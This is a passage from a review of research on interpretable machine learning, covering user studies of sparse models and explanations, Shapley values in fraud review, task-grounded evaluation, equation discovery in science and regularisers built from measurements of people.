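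The time people took rose with the number of operations, and some spent more than half an hour on a neural network. Accuracy clearly fell with the number of operations only among the trees. The operation counts of the regressions and networks did not overlap, so the data cannot separate the effect of size from that of model type. Some operations are also harder for people than others. Comparing a number with a threshold and multiplying −218 by 0.2 each count as one operation.

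### Two weights, eight weights and a strange apartment

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018; published 2021) tested simulation and error detection together. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The model used either two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight. Some participants saw its weights, and others saw only its predictions. With one exception, the researchers chose apartments for which the two models gave the same rounded prediction, so that differences in behaviour would come from the presentation.

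People who saw the two-feature model with its weights guessed its predictions best. People who saw all eight weights of the larger model guessed worst, even compared with people who saw no weights. In a pilot for one of the experiments, people who saw the two-feature model's weights also gave first estimates that were closer to predictions they had not yet seen, apparently because they had learned the weights from earlier apartments.

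Simulating the model better did not lead people to use it better. Those who saw the small, visible model followed its predictions no more closely than those who saw the large, hidden one. On ordinary apartments, people would have been more accurate on average if they had accepted the model's price.

To test whether people notice a model's mistakes, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Both models added $350,000 per bathroom, so the two extra bathrooms raised the prediction by $700,000. In the first two experiments, people who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not. The number of features did not strongly affect how much people corrected it.

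The harm from visible weights disappeared in the third experiment, in which people made their own estimates before they knew anything about the model. In the fourth, everyone saw the two-feature version, and some people also saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. People again did worse when they saw the weights without the warning, but seeing the weights made no significant difference when the warning was shown.

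Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute the harm to information overload. But participants in the fourth experiment saw only two weights, far fewer than any estimate of what people can hold in mind. Distraction may be a better explanation, since someone busy multiplying the number of bathrooms by $350,000 may not notice that three bathrooms is odd for a one-bedroom apartment. A smaller model would not prevent that kind of distraction, but a warning did.

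Readable weights did help the researchers themselves find mistakes. They designed the strange apartment after looking at the weights and noticing how heavily the model weighted bathrooms. Readable weights may therefore be more useful to an analyst who has time to look for faults in a model than to someone who prices one apartment after another.

Some evidence also suggests that simplicity helps people learn where a model tends to fail. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an experiment with 25 people that identified three ways to improve participants' mental models of an AI system: removing irrelevant features, making the system's errors less random, and simplifying its decision boundary, which separates the cases it accepts from those it rejects. The first and third resemble what regularisers do, but learning a pattern of errors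 over many cases is different from spotting a single error.

### Sparse explanations in fraud review

Most participants in these experiments were lay people working on invented or unfamiliar tasks. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) came closer to real use. Its 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, reviewed 3,735 cases in an interface modelled on professional risk tools. The cases came from five datasets on card fraud, two kinds of credit, income and the health of pregnant women. A logistic regression or a set of boosted decision trees gave each case a risk score.

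The explanations were Shapley values. These take the difference between a model's output for one case and its output for a reference case, and divide it among the features. For a model that adds up points, like the loan card, each feature's share is its points for the applicant minus its points for the reference. The table gives these values for a refused applicant from the earlier examples, who scored −38, against two references. The first is the typical accepted applicant, who scores 40. The second matches the refused applicant except that its utilisation is 0.5, and scores −11.

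| Reference | Utilisation | Income | 30–59 days late | 90 or more days late | Total | L1/L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores 40 | −53 | −3 | −22 | 0 | −78 | 1.36 |
| Scores −11 | −27 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −27 | 1.00 |

Both rows describe the same model and the same applicant, but the second explanation is sparser. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues measured sparsity by the ratio in the last column, which divides the sum of the absolute shares by the square root of the sum of their squares. The ratio is 1 when one feature accounts for the whole total and 2 when four features have equal shares, so a lower ratio means a sparser explanation.

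The study compared eight variants of Shapley values that differ in what they substitute for a missing feature. Some variants use a fixed reference such as zero or the average. Others average over many past cases, some of them accounting for how the features are related, and two use cases chosen for the predictions they receive. Participants saw the variants in random order, and saw no explanation for some cases. For each case, they decided whether it was risky and rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong. They also rated any explanation they saw as clear or confusing.

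No variant reliably improved participants' decisions. The odds of a correct decision were between 0.76 and 1.19 times those for reviews without an explanation, and no ratio differed significantly from 1. The estimates are not precise enough to rule out a moderate benefit, since the 95% interval for the best variant runs from about 0.8 to 1.7. The error in the model's score mattered much more, with an odds ratio of 0.19. Cases that the model gets wrong may be hard for people too, but the explanations did not noticeably help participants overcome the model's mistakes.

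The explanations did make participants more confident. Three variants raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by about 50% to 60%, and the odds ratios for the other five were also above 1. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that this combination risks automation bias, in which people rely on an automated system more than its performance justifies.

They also tested whether the sparsity of an explanation predicted how participants felt about it. They report a negative association between sparsity and confidence, and interpret this to mean that people were less confident when explanations were sparser. But the direction is uncertain because they do not state whether they reversed the L1/L2 ratio before the analysis. If they did not, a negative association would mean that people were more confident with sparser explanations.

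The averages for the eight variants slightly favour their reading. Participants tended to find the sparsest variant confusing, while the least sparse one produced the highest confidence. Across all eight, the rank correlation of the L1/L2 ratio with confidence is only about 0.16. With clarity it is about 0.6, so participants tended to find the less sparse variants clearer. With just eight variants, either correlation could be due to chance. The study offers no support for the assumption that people find sparser explanations clearer, and only weak evidence that they find them less clear.

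Even if sparser explanations lower confidence, participants might understand them just as well. Accuracy was about the same with every variant, so the extra confidence that came with some of them didn't reflect better accuracy. Lage and colleagues cite a 2015 study of clinical decision support with a similar pattern, in which very detailed explanations increased trust but led to over-reliance, while short ones prevented over-reliance but lowered trust.

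The effect on confidence may not be general. In *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025), a study of predictions about business processes, none of three explanation styles significantly changed people's confidence, and explanations based on feature importance slightly lowered their agreement. A 2024 survey by Rong and colleagues, cited in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, found that user studies often produce conflicting results on whether explanations improve trust, understanding or performance.

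The fraud study provides little evidence about limits on the number of features. Its interface always showed the four features with the largest shares, so participants saw four bars whether or not the explanation was sparse. The explanations varied in how unequal the bars were. A lender choosing between a card with four features and one with eight would need evidence from a different experiment.

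### Few concepts, but the wrong ones

In the study by Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, the number of items did vary. They examined concept bottleneck models, which are neural networks that first score an image on named concepts, such as "red bill", and then classify the image from those scores. A sparsity penalty can limit how many concepts are active for each image. Panousis and Marcos argue that a short list is of little use if the concepts on it are wrong, and propose a measure called Clarity, the harmonic mean of three quantities:

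Clarity = 3 / (1/S + 1/P + 1/A)

Clarity is the harmonic mean of the share of concepts that are inactive (S), the share of active concepts that are present in the image (P), and the model's accuracy (A), so it is low if any one of these is low. One bird classifier had about 8 of 312 concepts active per image (S = 0.974), but only 17.5% of those were correct. Its accuracy was 0.688 and its Clarity was 0.37. Another classifier had about 11 active concepts, of which 54% were correct, and its Clarity was 0.72, although a measure of sparsity alone would favour the first.

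Panousis and Marcos showed 50 people 30 images each, with the active concepts and their contributions to the model's decision. Participants judged whether the model had classified each image correctly, on a scale from −2 to 2. The average judgement for each model had a correlation of 0.97 with Clarity, 0.94 with the share of correct concepts and 0.63 with sparsity, though the correlation with sparsity was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). Sparsity had no effect once the analysis took Clarity into account, and leaving sparsity out of the Clarity formula did not weaken Clarity's correlation with the judgements.

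These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because their p-values imply that each rests on only eight averages. Panousis and Marcos call the average judgement "trust", and it measures how far people believed the models, not how well people told right classifications from wrong ones. Its correlation with the models' actual accuracy was −0.47, which was not significant but gives no sign that people trusted the more accurate models more. The study suggests that people look at whether the listed concepts match the picture, and that a short list does not make up for a mismatch.

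### Which links have support

The best-supported link is between a model's size and the time people take to use it. In a formal statement of this link, the regulariser limits the number of lines in a rule set, the user is an adult who has passed some practice questions, and the task is to find the output with the rules in view. Lage and colleagues' data give the testable claim that, between two and ten lines, removing a line shortens the task by about a second. The earlier version of their experiment gave a larger figure, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. People also predict a model's output more accurately when they see two weights instead of eight, and when a case takes fewer steps through a decision tree.

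Researchers cannot make a comparable claim about error detection or decision quality. Using fewer features did not clearly help people correct a bad apartment price, and none of the explanations reliably improved fraud reviews. A loan officer would probably compute scores faster with a four-feature card than with an eight-feature card, but these experiments give little reason to expect the officer to catch more wrongful refusals.

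Most of the experiments also varied what people saw rather than the model that produced the predictions. Lage and colleagues wrote their rules by hand, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues deliberately kept the predictions the same, and Oliveira e Silva and colleagues explained the same models in eight ways. This design usefully separates the effect of reading a simpler model from the effect of getting different predictions. But a short explanation of a large model leaves out things that a small model does not contain, so a reader may not do equally well with both.

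## What different applications need from an interpretable model

A loan officer with a queue of applicants benefits from a scorecard that is quick to use, but a regulator with a month to look for discrimination may not care how long each score takes. Doshi-Velez and Kim expected such differences. In 2017 they suggested four factors that might make two tasks require similar explanations, as hypotheses for researchers to test in simple experiments with people.

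### What might make two tasks alike

Applications differ in how much of a model's behaviour the user needs to understand. Someone looking for bias, or for general patterns in nature, has to know how the whole model behaves, while a refused applicant needs the reasons for one decision. Applications also differ in what the formal problem leaves out, and how much. One person may want to check that a self-driving car handles an exact list of situations, while another may want to check that it drives safely in cities, a goal nobody can specify completely. Finally, users differ in how much time and expertise they have. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought that experts might prefer a somewhat larger model over a smaller, more opaque one if the larger model confirms what they know.

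The table applies the four factors to two people from the lending example and to a physicist.

| Factor | Refused applicant | Compliance officer | Physicist looking for a law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | one decision | every decision | the whole model |
| What the formal problem leaves out | which reasons would help this person | whether a banned feature has any effect | what counts as knowledge |
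| Time | minutes | hours or days | days or longer |
| Expertise | own finances | lending rules | theory of the field |

If these are the right factors, evidence from one task should apply to another with the same profile, even in a different field. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested that preventing medical errors at the bedside might resemble moderating social media, because both involve quick decisions about individual cases.

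### A matrix of tasks and methods

Their matrix of tasks and methods was meant to find such factors from data. Each row is a real task, each column is a method, and each cell records how well people do the task with that method. One cell might hold the results of doctors who used a decision tree less than four levels deep to identify pneumonia in patients under 30. Let Gᵢⱼ be the improvement that method j brings on task i. If k hidden factors account for most of the differences between cells, then

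Gᵢⱼ ≈ aᵢ₁b₁ⱼ + … + aᵢₖbₖⱼ

where each a measures how much a task depends on a factor and each b measures how much of that factor a method provides. Suppose that one factor is enough, that method A adds 4 points of accuracy on one task and 8 on another, and that method B adds 6 points on the first task. Method B should then add 12 points on the second, and nobody has to run that experiment.

A matrix of 100 tasks and 50 methods has 5,000 cells, but if two factors are enough, 296 independent numbers determine every cell. The factors would not come with labels, so someone would have to guess what each one represents, such as time pressure, and then test the guess.

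No matrix on this scale seems to exist. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, by Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), may come closest, with a comparison across three tasks. They tested two of the tasks with online workers, 20 for each type of explanation, and used Hase and Bansal's results for the third. LIME shows the weights of a linear model fitted to the original model's outputs near the case in question. Anchors gives a short condition that usually fixes the output. SHAP estimates Shapley values, and GAM is an additive model that shows each feature's contribution. The cells give the share of correct answers.

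| Task | LIME | Anchors | SHAP | GAM | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the model's output | 82% | 76% | not tested | not tested | 71% |
| Say whether the output rises if one feature rises | 69% | not tested | 41% | 46% | 49% |
| Say whether the training data had a certain fault | 48% | not tested | 67% | 64% | 41% |

The fault was that someone had replaced the ages of some high earners with the average age. LIME was clearly the best method for answering the "what if" question but helped little in finding the fault. SHAP and GAM were clearly better for that. The margins of error are 5 to 12 points, so smaller differences mean little.

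The loan card shows how Shapley values can mislead people about "what if" questions. An applicant who uses 5% of their credit limits gets 26 points for utilisation, and a reference applicant who uses 50% gets none, so utilisation has a Shapley value of +26 from comparing the two. Raising utilisation to 20% would lower this applicant's score by 10 points, but someone might read the positive value as meaning that higher utilisation raises the score. A weight from LIME does estimate the effect of a change.

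Three tasks are far too few to reveal hidden factors. Using LIME and SHAP as columns is also a problem, because they differ in many ways at once and comparing them does not isolate the property that made either useful. In an article on AIhub, the same research group complained that researchers optimise explanation methods for narrow technical objectives disconnected from the methods' claimed uses. A regulariser controls a property, such as the number of features, so linking it to a task requires an experiment that varies that property. Nofshin, Brown and colleagues, including Doshi-Velez, ran such an experiment in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024).

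### A refused applicant and a compliance officer

Two people looking at the same loan decision may have different tasks. A refused applicant wants to know what change would help, and the few factors that matter most are usually enough. A compliance officer has to find out whether the model used a banned feature, however small its effect.

Suppose a lender's model is the loan card plus a hidden rule that takes 4 points from women. If the refused applicant who scored −38 in the earlier examples is a woman, she now scores −42. Her Shapley values, measured against a man with the typical accepted record, are as follows:

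| Explanation | Utilisation | 30–59 days late | Sex | Income | Total shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features | −53 | −22 | −4 | −3 | −82 |
| Two largest | −53 | −22 | hidden | hidden | −75 |

The short explanation accounts for 91% of the difference and is useful to the applicant. If she brought both items to the level of the accepted record, her score would be 33, well above the invented pass mark of 20. But the explanation can't show the compliance officer whether the lender has a hidden rule, because the two numbers would be the same without one. Showing three features would expose the rule in this case, but a banned feature can come last in the list, so only a complete list is certain to include it.

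A small weight can also decide a case, since a woman who scores 23 on the card would fail with 19. For the first applicant, the rule changed the score but not the decision, so the officer also has to settle whether "using" a feature means affecting the score or affecting the outcome. An officer with access to the model could check for either effect without an explanation, by changing the recorded sex and running the model again.

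One of the models in Nofshin and colleagues' experiment has the same difficulty built in. It applies different weights to different groups of cases. Two of the groups have identical weights except on the banned feature, which has a weight of 0.2 in one group and 0 in the other. The two weights largest in magnitude are 1 and −0.9 in both groups, so an explanation that shows only those two looks the same whether or not the model uses the banned feature.

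### Properties as formulas

Nofshin and colleagues studied explanations that consist of a weight for each feature. Let f be the model and w the list of weights for a case x. They defined three properties, each as a loss, so smaller is better.

Sparsity is the number of non-zero weights, the same L0 count as for a linear model.

Faithfulness measures how often the explanation gives the wrong output for cases x′ close to x. For a model with yes/no outputs, the explanation predicts yes when the weighted sum w · x′ is above zero, and the loss is

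E[ 1[ f(x′) ≠ 1[w · x′ > 0] ] ],

the average rate of disagreement, where 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. For a model with numerical outputs, the loss is the average squared difference between f(x′) and w · x′.

Robustness measures how much the explanation changes between similar cases. If w′ is the explanation for x′, the loss is

max ‖w − w′‖ / ‖x − x′‖ over all x′ within a distance r of x.

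An explanation that is the same for every case has a loss of zero, the best possible value, but may describe the model badly.

An explanation whose weights are all zero would be perfectly sparse but useless, so Nofshin and colleagues made every explanation as faithful as they could within the limits of its type. They compared four types: explanations that only had to be faithful, sparse explanations with two non-zero weights, robust explanations with the same weights for every case, and explanations that were both sparse and robust.

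How much faithfulness a sparse explanation loses depends on the model. One model used only one of two features at a time, and a third feature determined which. Sparse explanations disagreed with this model in only 4% of cases. In the model with the banned feature, most features had some weight, and keeping only the two largest weights raised the disagreement from 5% to 45%, which is close to guessing.

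### Simulated users and real ones

Testing every combination of task, model and explanation on people would be expensive, so Nofshin and colleagues began with simulated users. Each was a small decision tree, at most two splits deep, that learned a task from ten examples. One version could add up all the weighted features, while the other had limited attention and added up only the two with the largest weights. Three tasks, three models and two kinds of user gave 18 combinations, of which ten showed clear differences between explanations. The researchers chose four of these ten to test with people.

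| Task | Simulated user | Best explanation in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Detect use of a banned feature | unlimited | faithful |
| Say whether a changed input raises or lowers the output | unlimited | robust |
| Predict the output | unlimited | faithful and sparse about equal |
| Predict the output | limited | sparse |

The last two rows use the same model and the same explanations, so the advantage of sparsity comes entirely from the limit on the user's attention. This supports the 2017 hypothesis that the time available matters, at least for simulated users.

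The result for "what if" questions depends on how far the input moves. The model for this task adds a steady trend to a rapid wave, and one of its terms is 20x + 5 sin(20x), whose slope varies between −80 and 120. Where the slope is −80, an explanation that is faithful to the immediate surroundings implies that raising x lowers the output. But if x rises by 1, the trend adds 20 and the wave subtracts at most 10, so the output rises. A robust explanation, which always gives the trend of 20, correctly predicts this. It is also more faithful over a distance of 1, so this result may show only that an explanation should be faithful over the range the question covers.

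For the study with people, Nofshin and colleagues recruited 287 online participants and kept the 156 who passed a comprehension check. Participants diagnosed aliens, judged changes in their risk scores, or checked whether a doctor had used a forbidden trait called glow. Each saw one type of explanation, practised on ten examples and answered 30 questions. Some worked against a countdown, which was meant to imitate limited attention.

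The simulation had predicted 17 differences between pairs of explanations, and 7 were statistically significant among real users. All three predictions about banned features held, with faithful explanations beating every other type. One participant who saw sparse explanations noticed that the weight for glow was zero even in examples where the doctor had used it, and doubted whether to rely on the explanations at all.

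The evidence about limited attention is weaker. Nofshin and colleagues write that people under time pressure did better with sparse explanations than with faithful ones (p < 0.01), but their table of results shows no significant difference among all participants. They suggest that time pressure may explain why earlier studies disagreed about the importance of short explanations, though this result is too uncertain to confirm that.

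The results supported 7 of the 17 predictions, but the other ten could still be true. Each group had about ten people, and with groups that small, a difference usually has to exceed one standard deviation to be detected reliably. Nofshin and colleagues found no case in which people clearly did better with the explanation that the simulation had ranked lower, but they used one-sided tests, which can detect a difference only in the predicted direction.

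They also report that 13 of the 17 predictions held among the better-performing half of each group. They reason that some participants never worked out how to use the explanations. Scores in one task support this, since they formed two clusters, one near perfect and one near guessing. But choosing people by their results makes each group look more uniform than it is, so differences reach significance more easily. The higher figure is a reason to repeat the study with more people, but it shouldn't be treated as a second success rate.

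According to their notes on strategy, participants given robust explanations in the "what if" task often ignored them and worked out a rule from the practice examples. Nofshin and colleagues suggest that an explanation that never changes may be easier to ignore. If so, robustness helped people do the task without helping them understand the explanation. The study had no group without explanations, so it cannot show whether any of the four types was better than no explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) includes that comparison for language models. A predictor guesses how a model will answer a changed question, first without an explanation of the model's original answer and then with one.

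The 7 confirmed differences support using simulated users to decide which experiments are worth running. They do not show how often the choice of property matters in practice, because Nofshin and colleagues deliberately used models in which the properties conflict and tested only combinations with clear simulated differences. Evidence from people suggests that limiting an explanation to two weights makes the banned-features task harder, which is one reason to doubt that a single penalty could suit every task.

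### What an explanation is worth in a decision

Nofshin and colleagues measured how often people were right, but a wrongly refused loan and a wrongly granted one can have very different costs. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proposes valuing an explanation by how much it improves a specified decision. The researcher has to list the possible actions a and states of the world s, such as whether an applicant will repay, and assign a utility u(a, s) to each combination.

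The calculation starts with an ideal decision-maker who knows all the relevant probabilities. Without any information about the case, the best this agent can do is

R₀ = maxₐ E[u(a, s)].

If the agent also sees the features x of each case, the expected result is

R_X = Eₓ[ maxₐ E[u(a, s) | x] ].

The difference, Δ = R_X − R₀, is the most anyone could gain from using the features well. Guo and colleagues call it the theoretic value of explanation. It depends on the decision, not on any particular explanation, so a researcher can calculate it before designing one.

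Suppose that 80% of loan applicants would repay and that each right decision is worth 1. Approving everyone gives an average of 0.80. If the best possible use of the features gives 0.90, the features can add at most Δ = 0.10. If loan officers already reach 0.83 without an explanation, they can gain at most another 0.07, which Guo and colleagues call the human-complementary value. The behavioural value, measured in an experiment, is the average result with the explanation minus the average result without it. If officers reach 0.85 with the explanation, its behavioural value is 0.02 out of a possible 0.07.

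The ideal agent gains nothing from an explanation, because the explanation is computed from the features and the model's prediction, which the agent already has. Guo and colleagues prove this and conclude that anyone who offers an explanation is assuming that people fail to use all the information they already have. Removing weights to make an explanation sparser can never help the ideal agent either, so any benefit of sparsity has to come from people's limitations.

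Guo and colleagues used the method to re-analyse two earlier studies. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Without explanations, they achieved only about a fifth of the possible improvement over guessing, so explanations had plenty of room to help. Highlighting the words that had influenced the model raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8. But highlighting random words also raised it by 7 points, with a 95% interval from 3 to 10. Much of the benefit may therefore have had nothing to do with what the highlights showed about the model.

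In the other study, people judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive. Four types of explanation changed their accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. Guo and colleagues found that all but one type contained almost no useful information beyond what people's own decisions already reflected. They argue that a researcher could have predicted the result by first testing people without explanations. They also cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies, which found that explanations did not significantly improve decisions. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found much the same in fraud reviews.

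In a third example, the task was to decide whether a neural network had been trained on toxic comments, using a list of its most important internal features. The ideal agent gained nothing from extending the list beyond three features. The actual judge, a language model standing in for a person, gained 2 percentage points with a list of three features, 3 with four and 4 with five. The limited judge therefore benefited from a longer list than the ideal agent needed, although the usual argument for sparsity is that limited users need shorter lists. People might respond differently.

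This approach requires a correct answer and some labelled cases. When researchers are unsure about the utilities, Guo and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation over a class of them, but someone still has to define the states. That is possible in the compliance officer's case, because the model either uses sex or does not. It is harder in the cases that led Doshi-Velez and Kim to call for interpretability, because no one can assign a utility to noticing a kind of unfairness that nobody has thought of.

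### Sparse equations and physical mechanisms

Doshi-Velez and Kim observed that we have no complete way of stating what knowledge is, so scientists ask for explanations they can turn into knowledge. Many researchers in physics and engineering now use sparse regression to look for equations. One popular method, SINDy, starts with a library of possible terms, such as powers and derivatives of the measured quantities, and keeps the few that best describe how a system changes.

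Rowan and Doostan (2025) argue in *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning* that researchers in scientific machine learning confuse sparsity with interpretability. By their reading, all 16 papers they classify treat sparsity as at least part of what interpretability means, and only two also refer to mechanism, meaning the physical process that a term represents.

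They illustrate the difference with a beam that is fixed at one end and pushed at the other. Suppose that regression gives the displacement u for a force F as

u = λ₁F − λ₂F², with λ₁ and λ₂ positive.

Anyone can see from this equation that displacement grows until F = λ₁/(2λ₂) and then shrinks. Prior knowledge of beams is what lets an engineer dismiss the shrinking as an error outside the range of the data, and recognise the first term as ordinary elasticity and the second as stiffening at large displacements. If F were instead hours of study and u a test result, the equation would be just as short and easy to calculate, but nobody could say what process either term represents.

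Rowan and Doostan define a learned model as interpretable if scientists can derive it from basic physical principles, or if it is an empirical component of a model they can derive that way. The definition does not include sparsity. What counts as basic depends on the field, so an engineer may start from Newton's laws even though a physicist can derive them from general relativity.

Two of their examples show how differently the definitions classify equations. The first describes the concentration c of a substance over time t and position x:

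∂c/∂t + λ₁ ∂c/∂x − λ₂ ∂²c/∂x² − λ₃c + λ₄ |∂c/∂x| c = 0.

The λ₁ term represents transport by a flow, the λ₂ term diffusion, and the λ₃ term a chemical reaction. The equation's remaining term is about as short as these, but it corresponds to no known process, so Rowan and Doostan do not count the equation as interpretable. Their other example is a formula for the energy stored in a deformed material, which contains many logarithms and exponentials. They count this formula as interpretable because its role in mechanics is clear, and they would still do so if it were a large neural network.

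Rowan and Doostan's definition of interpretability may not suit every purpose. It concerns what a quantity means and how it fits into a theory, whereas simulatability concerns whether a person can work out the quantity's value. Knowing that a network's output is stored energy does not help an engineer work out how much energy a given stretch will store. A short formula does help with that, even when it adds nothing to the engineer's understanding of what the quantity means or how it fits into a theory.

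Under Kepler's third law of planetary motion, the square of a planet's orbital period is proportional to the cube of its orbit's semi-major axis, so a planet with an axis four times as long takes eight times as long to go round. Kepler could make such predictions but did not know why the law held. Rowan and Doostan consider Kepler's laws interpretable only from when Newton derived them from his mechanics and the inverse square law of gravity, about 70 years later. They find it ironic that papers on equation discovery so often cite Kepler as their model.

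Rowan and Doostan accept that, under their definition, a truly new basic principle cannot be interpretable, because there is nothing more basic to derive it from. An unfamiliar term is also not interpretable when a program first finds it. They therefore see a tension in the hope that machine learning will make discoveries that are both revolutionary and interpretable.

Rowan and Doostan themselves make the best argument for sparsity in science, which is that someone may later derive a short equation from theory. Newton could show that Kepler's laws followed from his theory because they were simple enough to appear at the end of a derivation. A neural network that predicted the planets' motions equally well would not have given him a comparable target, because such functions rarely appear in the basic equations of physics. On this view, penalising the number of terms is a bet that nature follows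 simple laws, and the argument does not depend on how many items a physicist can hold in mind.

History offers some support for the bet, though people are more likely to remember the short equations that someone later explained than those no one did. The explanation can also take a long time, as with the simple gas laws, which scientists knew for decades without learning from them how molecules behave. Rowan and Doostan also limit the argument to equations that someone might eventually derive, and doubt that sparsity has much value for empirical relations such as the stored-energy formula.

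## Regularisers built from measurements of people

Engineers need an empirical relation, such as the stored-energy formula, to be easy to use whether or not anyone derives it from theory. Penalising the number of terms relies on a guess that fewer terms make a formula easier to use. From 2017, several groups tried to replace such guesses with penalties closer to what people do. They first counted the steps a reader would take, and later used response times, survey answers and simulated readers.

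### Counting a reader's steps

Even a neural network with a few dozen units has too many weights for anyone to step through. Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, a paper that Doshi-Velez co-wrote, therefore penalised a network according to how long it takes to follow a decision tree that imitates it. A program fits a tree to the network's yes-or-no predictions, prunes the tree, and counts the splits that each of N training cases passes through. The penalty is the average:

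Ω = (1/N) · Σₙ (path length of case n)

Wu and colleagues chose average path length over the total number of splits because someone predicting one case follows only one path. Suppose nine loan applicants in ten reach a leaf after two splits and the rest after eight. The average path length is 0.9 · 2 + 0.1 · 8 = 2.6. This is shorter than in a tree where every applicant passes through three splits, although that tree has fewer splits in total.

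Networks learn through small adjustments to their weights, but a small adjustment usually leaves the tree unchanged or alters it abruptly, so the average path length provides no useful gradient for training. Wu and colleagues therefore trained a separate small network to estimate the path length from the weights, and used its smooth estimate as the penalty.

They tested the method on records of 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis. When the imitating trees had average paths of 2 to 10 splits, networks trained this way ranked patients' risks better than networks with L1 or squared penalties. The gain was 0.05 to 0.1 on the same measure that was about 0.85 for both loan cards.

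Across all the tasks, the tree agreed with its network on only 81% to 93% of test cases, so a doctor who followed the tree perfectly would still mispredict the network's output for 7% to 19% of patients. The penalty has no term for this disagreement. Wu and colleagues describe the networks as easier for people to simulate, but they inferred this from path length. Their evidence from people consists of clinicians' comments. A sepsis specialist found it sensible that one tree used measures of breathing to predict the need for ventilation. Another tree gave some young patients with no organ failure a high risk of death, which prompted ideas about what the data had left out. Slack and colleagues later found that people made more mistakes on trees that took more operations to run. This supports the choice of path length for trees but does not resolve their disagreement with the networks.

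A follow-up, *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (Wu and Parbhoo, 2019), added a version for cases where one small tree imitates the network badly. This version uses a separate tree for each of several regions, which someone has to define in advance in terms people understand.

### Letting response times choose the model

A year before the experiments with alien meals and medicines, an overlapping group put people inside the search for a model. Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, treated a regulariser as a prior, meaning a preference among models that exists before anyone looks at the data. If p(M) is the prior for model M and p(X | M) measures how well M accounts for the data X, the best model maximises p(X | M) · p(M). Taking logarithms and reversing the sign gives

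minimise −log p(X | M) − log p(M),

which is a loss plus a penalty. The lasso, for example, corresponds to a prior that falls exponentially as the absolute weights grow.

Lage and colleagues wanted a prior that favours models people can simulate quickly. Let T(x, M) be the average time people take to work out M's output for input x, and let T_max be a generous cap. Then

p(M) is proportional to the average over x of max(0, T_max − T(x, M)).

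With a cap of 60 seconds, a model that people take 20 seconds to simulate has a prior a third higher than one that takes them 30. A high prior therefore implies fast simulation by definition, at least for the people and inputs in the experiment, so nobody has to validate a proxy separately. However, every evaluation of the prior requires a user study.

They reduced the number of studies with people by first screening models for accuracy. For each dataset, they trained hundreds of models with varied settings and kept only those above an accuracy threshold, which was 95% for telling edible mushrooms from poisonous ones and 80% for predicting income from census data. They treated the remaining models as about equally good and used people's response times to choose between them.

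The search then used a statistical model to choose which decision tree to test next. The model estimated each untested tree's response time from the times for trees that relied on similar features. The search subtracted the uncertainty from each estimate and tested the tree with the lowest result. For example, a tree estimated at 20 seconds, give or take 2, gets 18, and one estimated at 22, give or take 6, gets 16. The search would test the second tree, because it could turn out to be much faster.

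Lage and colleagues used simulations to show the risk of guessing a proxy for interpretability. They compared four proxies: average path length, the average number of distinct features on a path, the number of nodes and the number of features used. When they treated one proxy as the truth and optimised another, the best model by one measure sometimes ranked far down the list by the other. Computing the right proxy on a small sample of cases could also find better models than computing a wrong one on 1,000 cases, which supports using measurements of people even when they are less precise than a computed proxy.

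In the experiments with people, machine learning researchers answered eight questions about one tree in each of ten rounds. Response times fell as the search went on. The search settled on a tree with few nodes and short paths for the mushroom data and one with few features for the census data. Practice probably explains little of the improvement, since one person who took the same quiz ten times got only about two seconds faster. Lage and colleagues conclude that the best proxy differs between datasets. But they ran the search only once on each dataset, with nine people for the mushrooms and seven for the census, and the differences were not statistically significant.

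They had hoped to use the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, but a pilot there was too noisy. Thirty-three people averaged 31.6 seconds on a tree with medium path lengths, and 24 others averaged 30.9 seconds on a tree with long ones, with standard errors of 2 to 3 seconds. A full run with groups of this size would have cost about $1,000. The workers' times varied so much that an 80% chance of detecting a five-second difference would require about 130 people per tree. The main experiments gave steadier results because the same researchers answered questions about every tree, so differences between individuals mattered less. That design requires people who will come back for ten rounds.

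### A readability score for formulas

Another way to reduce the number of studies is to run one survey and use the answers to fit a score that a computer can apply to any model. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues, 2020) did this for mathematical expressions. In its online survey, 334 people each answered eight questions about randomly generated expressions. Four asked for the output or the matching graph, and four asked how the expression behaves as one variable changes, for example whether it stays within bounds.

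Participants also rated their confidence in each answer. Virgolin and colleagues grouped expressions with the same structural counts, and multiplied each group's share of correct answers by its average confidence. A linear model fitted to the resulting 73 data points gave

score = 79.1 − 0.2ℓ − 0.5o − 3.4a − 4.5c.

Here ℓ is the number of symbols (variables, constants and operations) and o is the number of operations. The count a covers operations other than addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, such as sines and roots, and c is the number of times one of these directly contains another.

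| | 3x₁ + x₂ | sin(cos(x₁ + x₂)) |
|---|---|---|
| Symbols, ℓ | 5 | 5 |
| Operations, o | 2 | 3 |
| Non-arithmetic operations, a | 0 | 2 |
| Direct nestings, c | 0 | 1 |
| Score | 77.1 | 65.3 |

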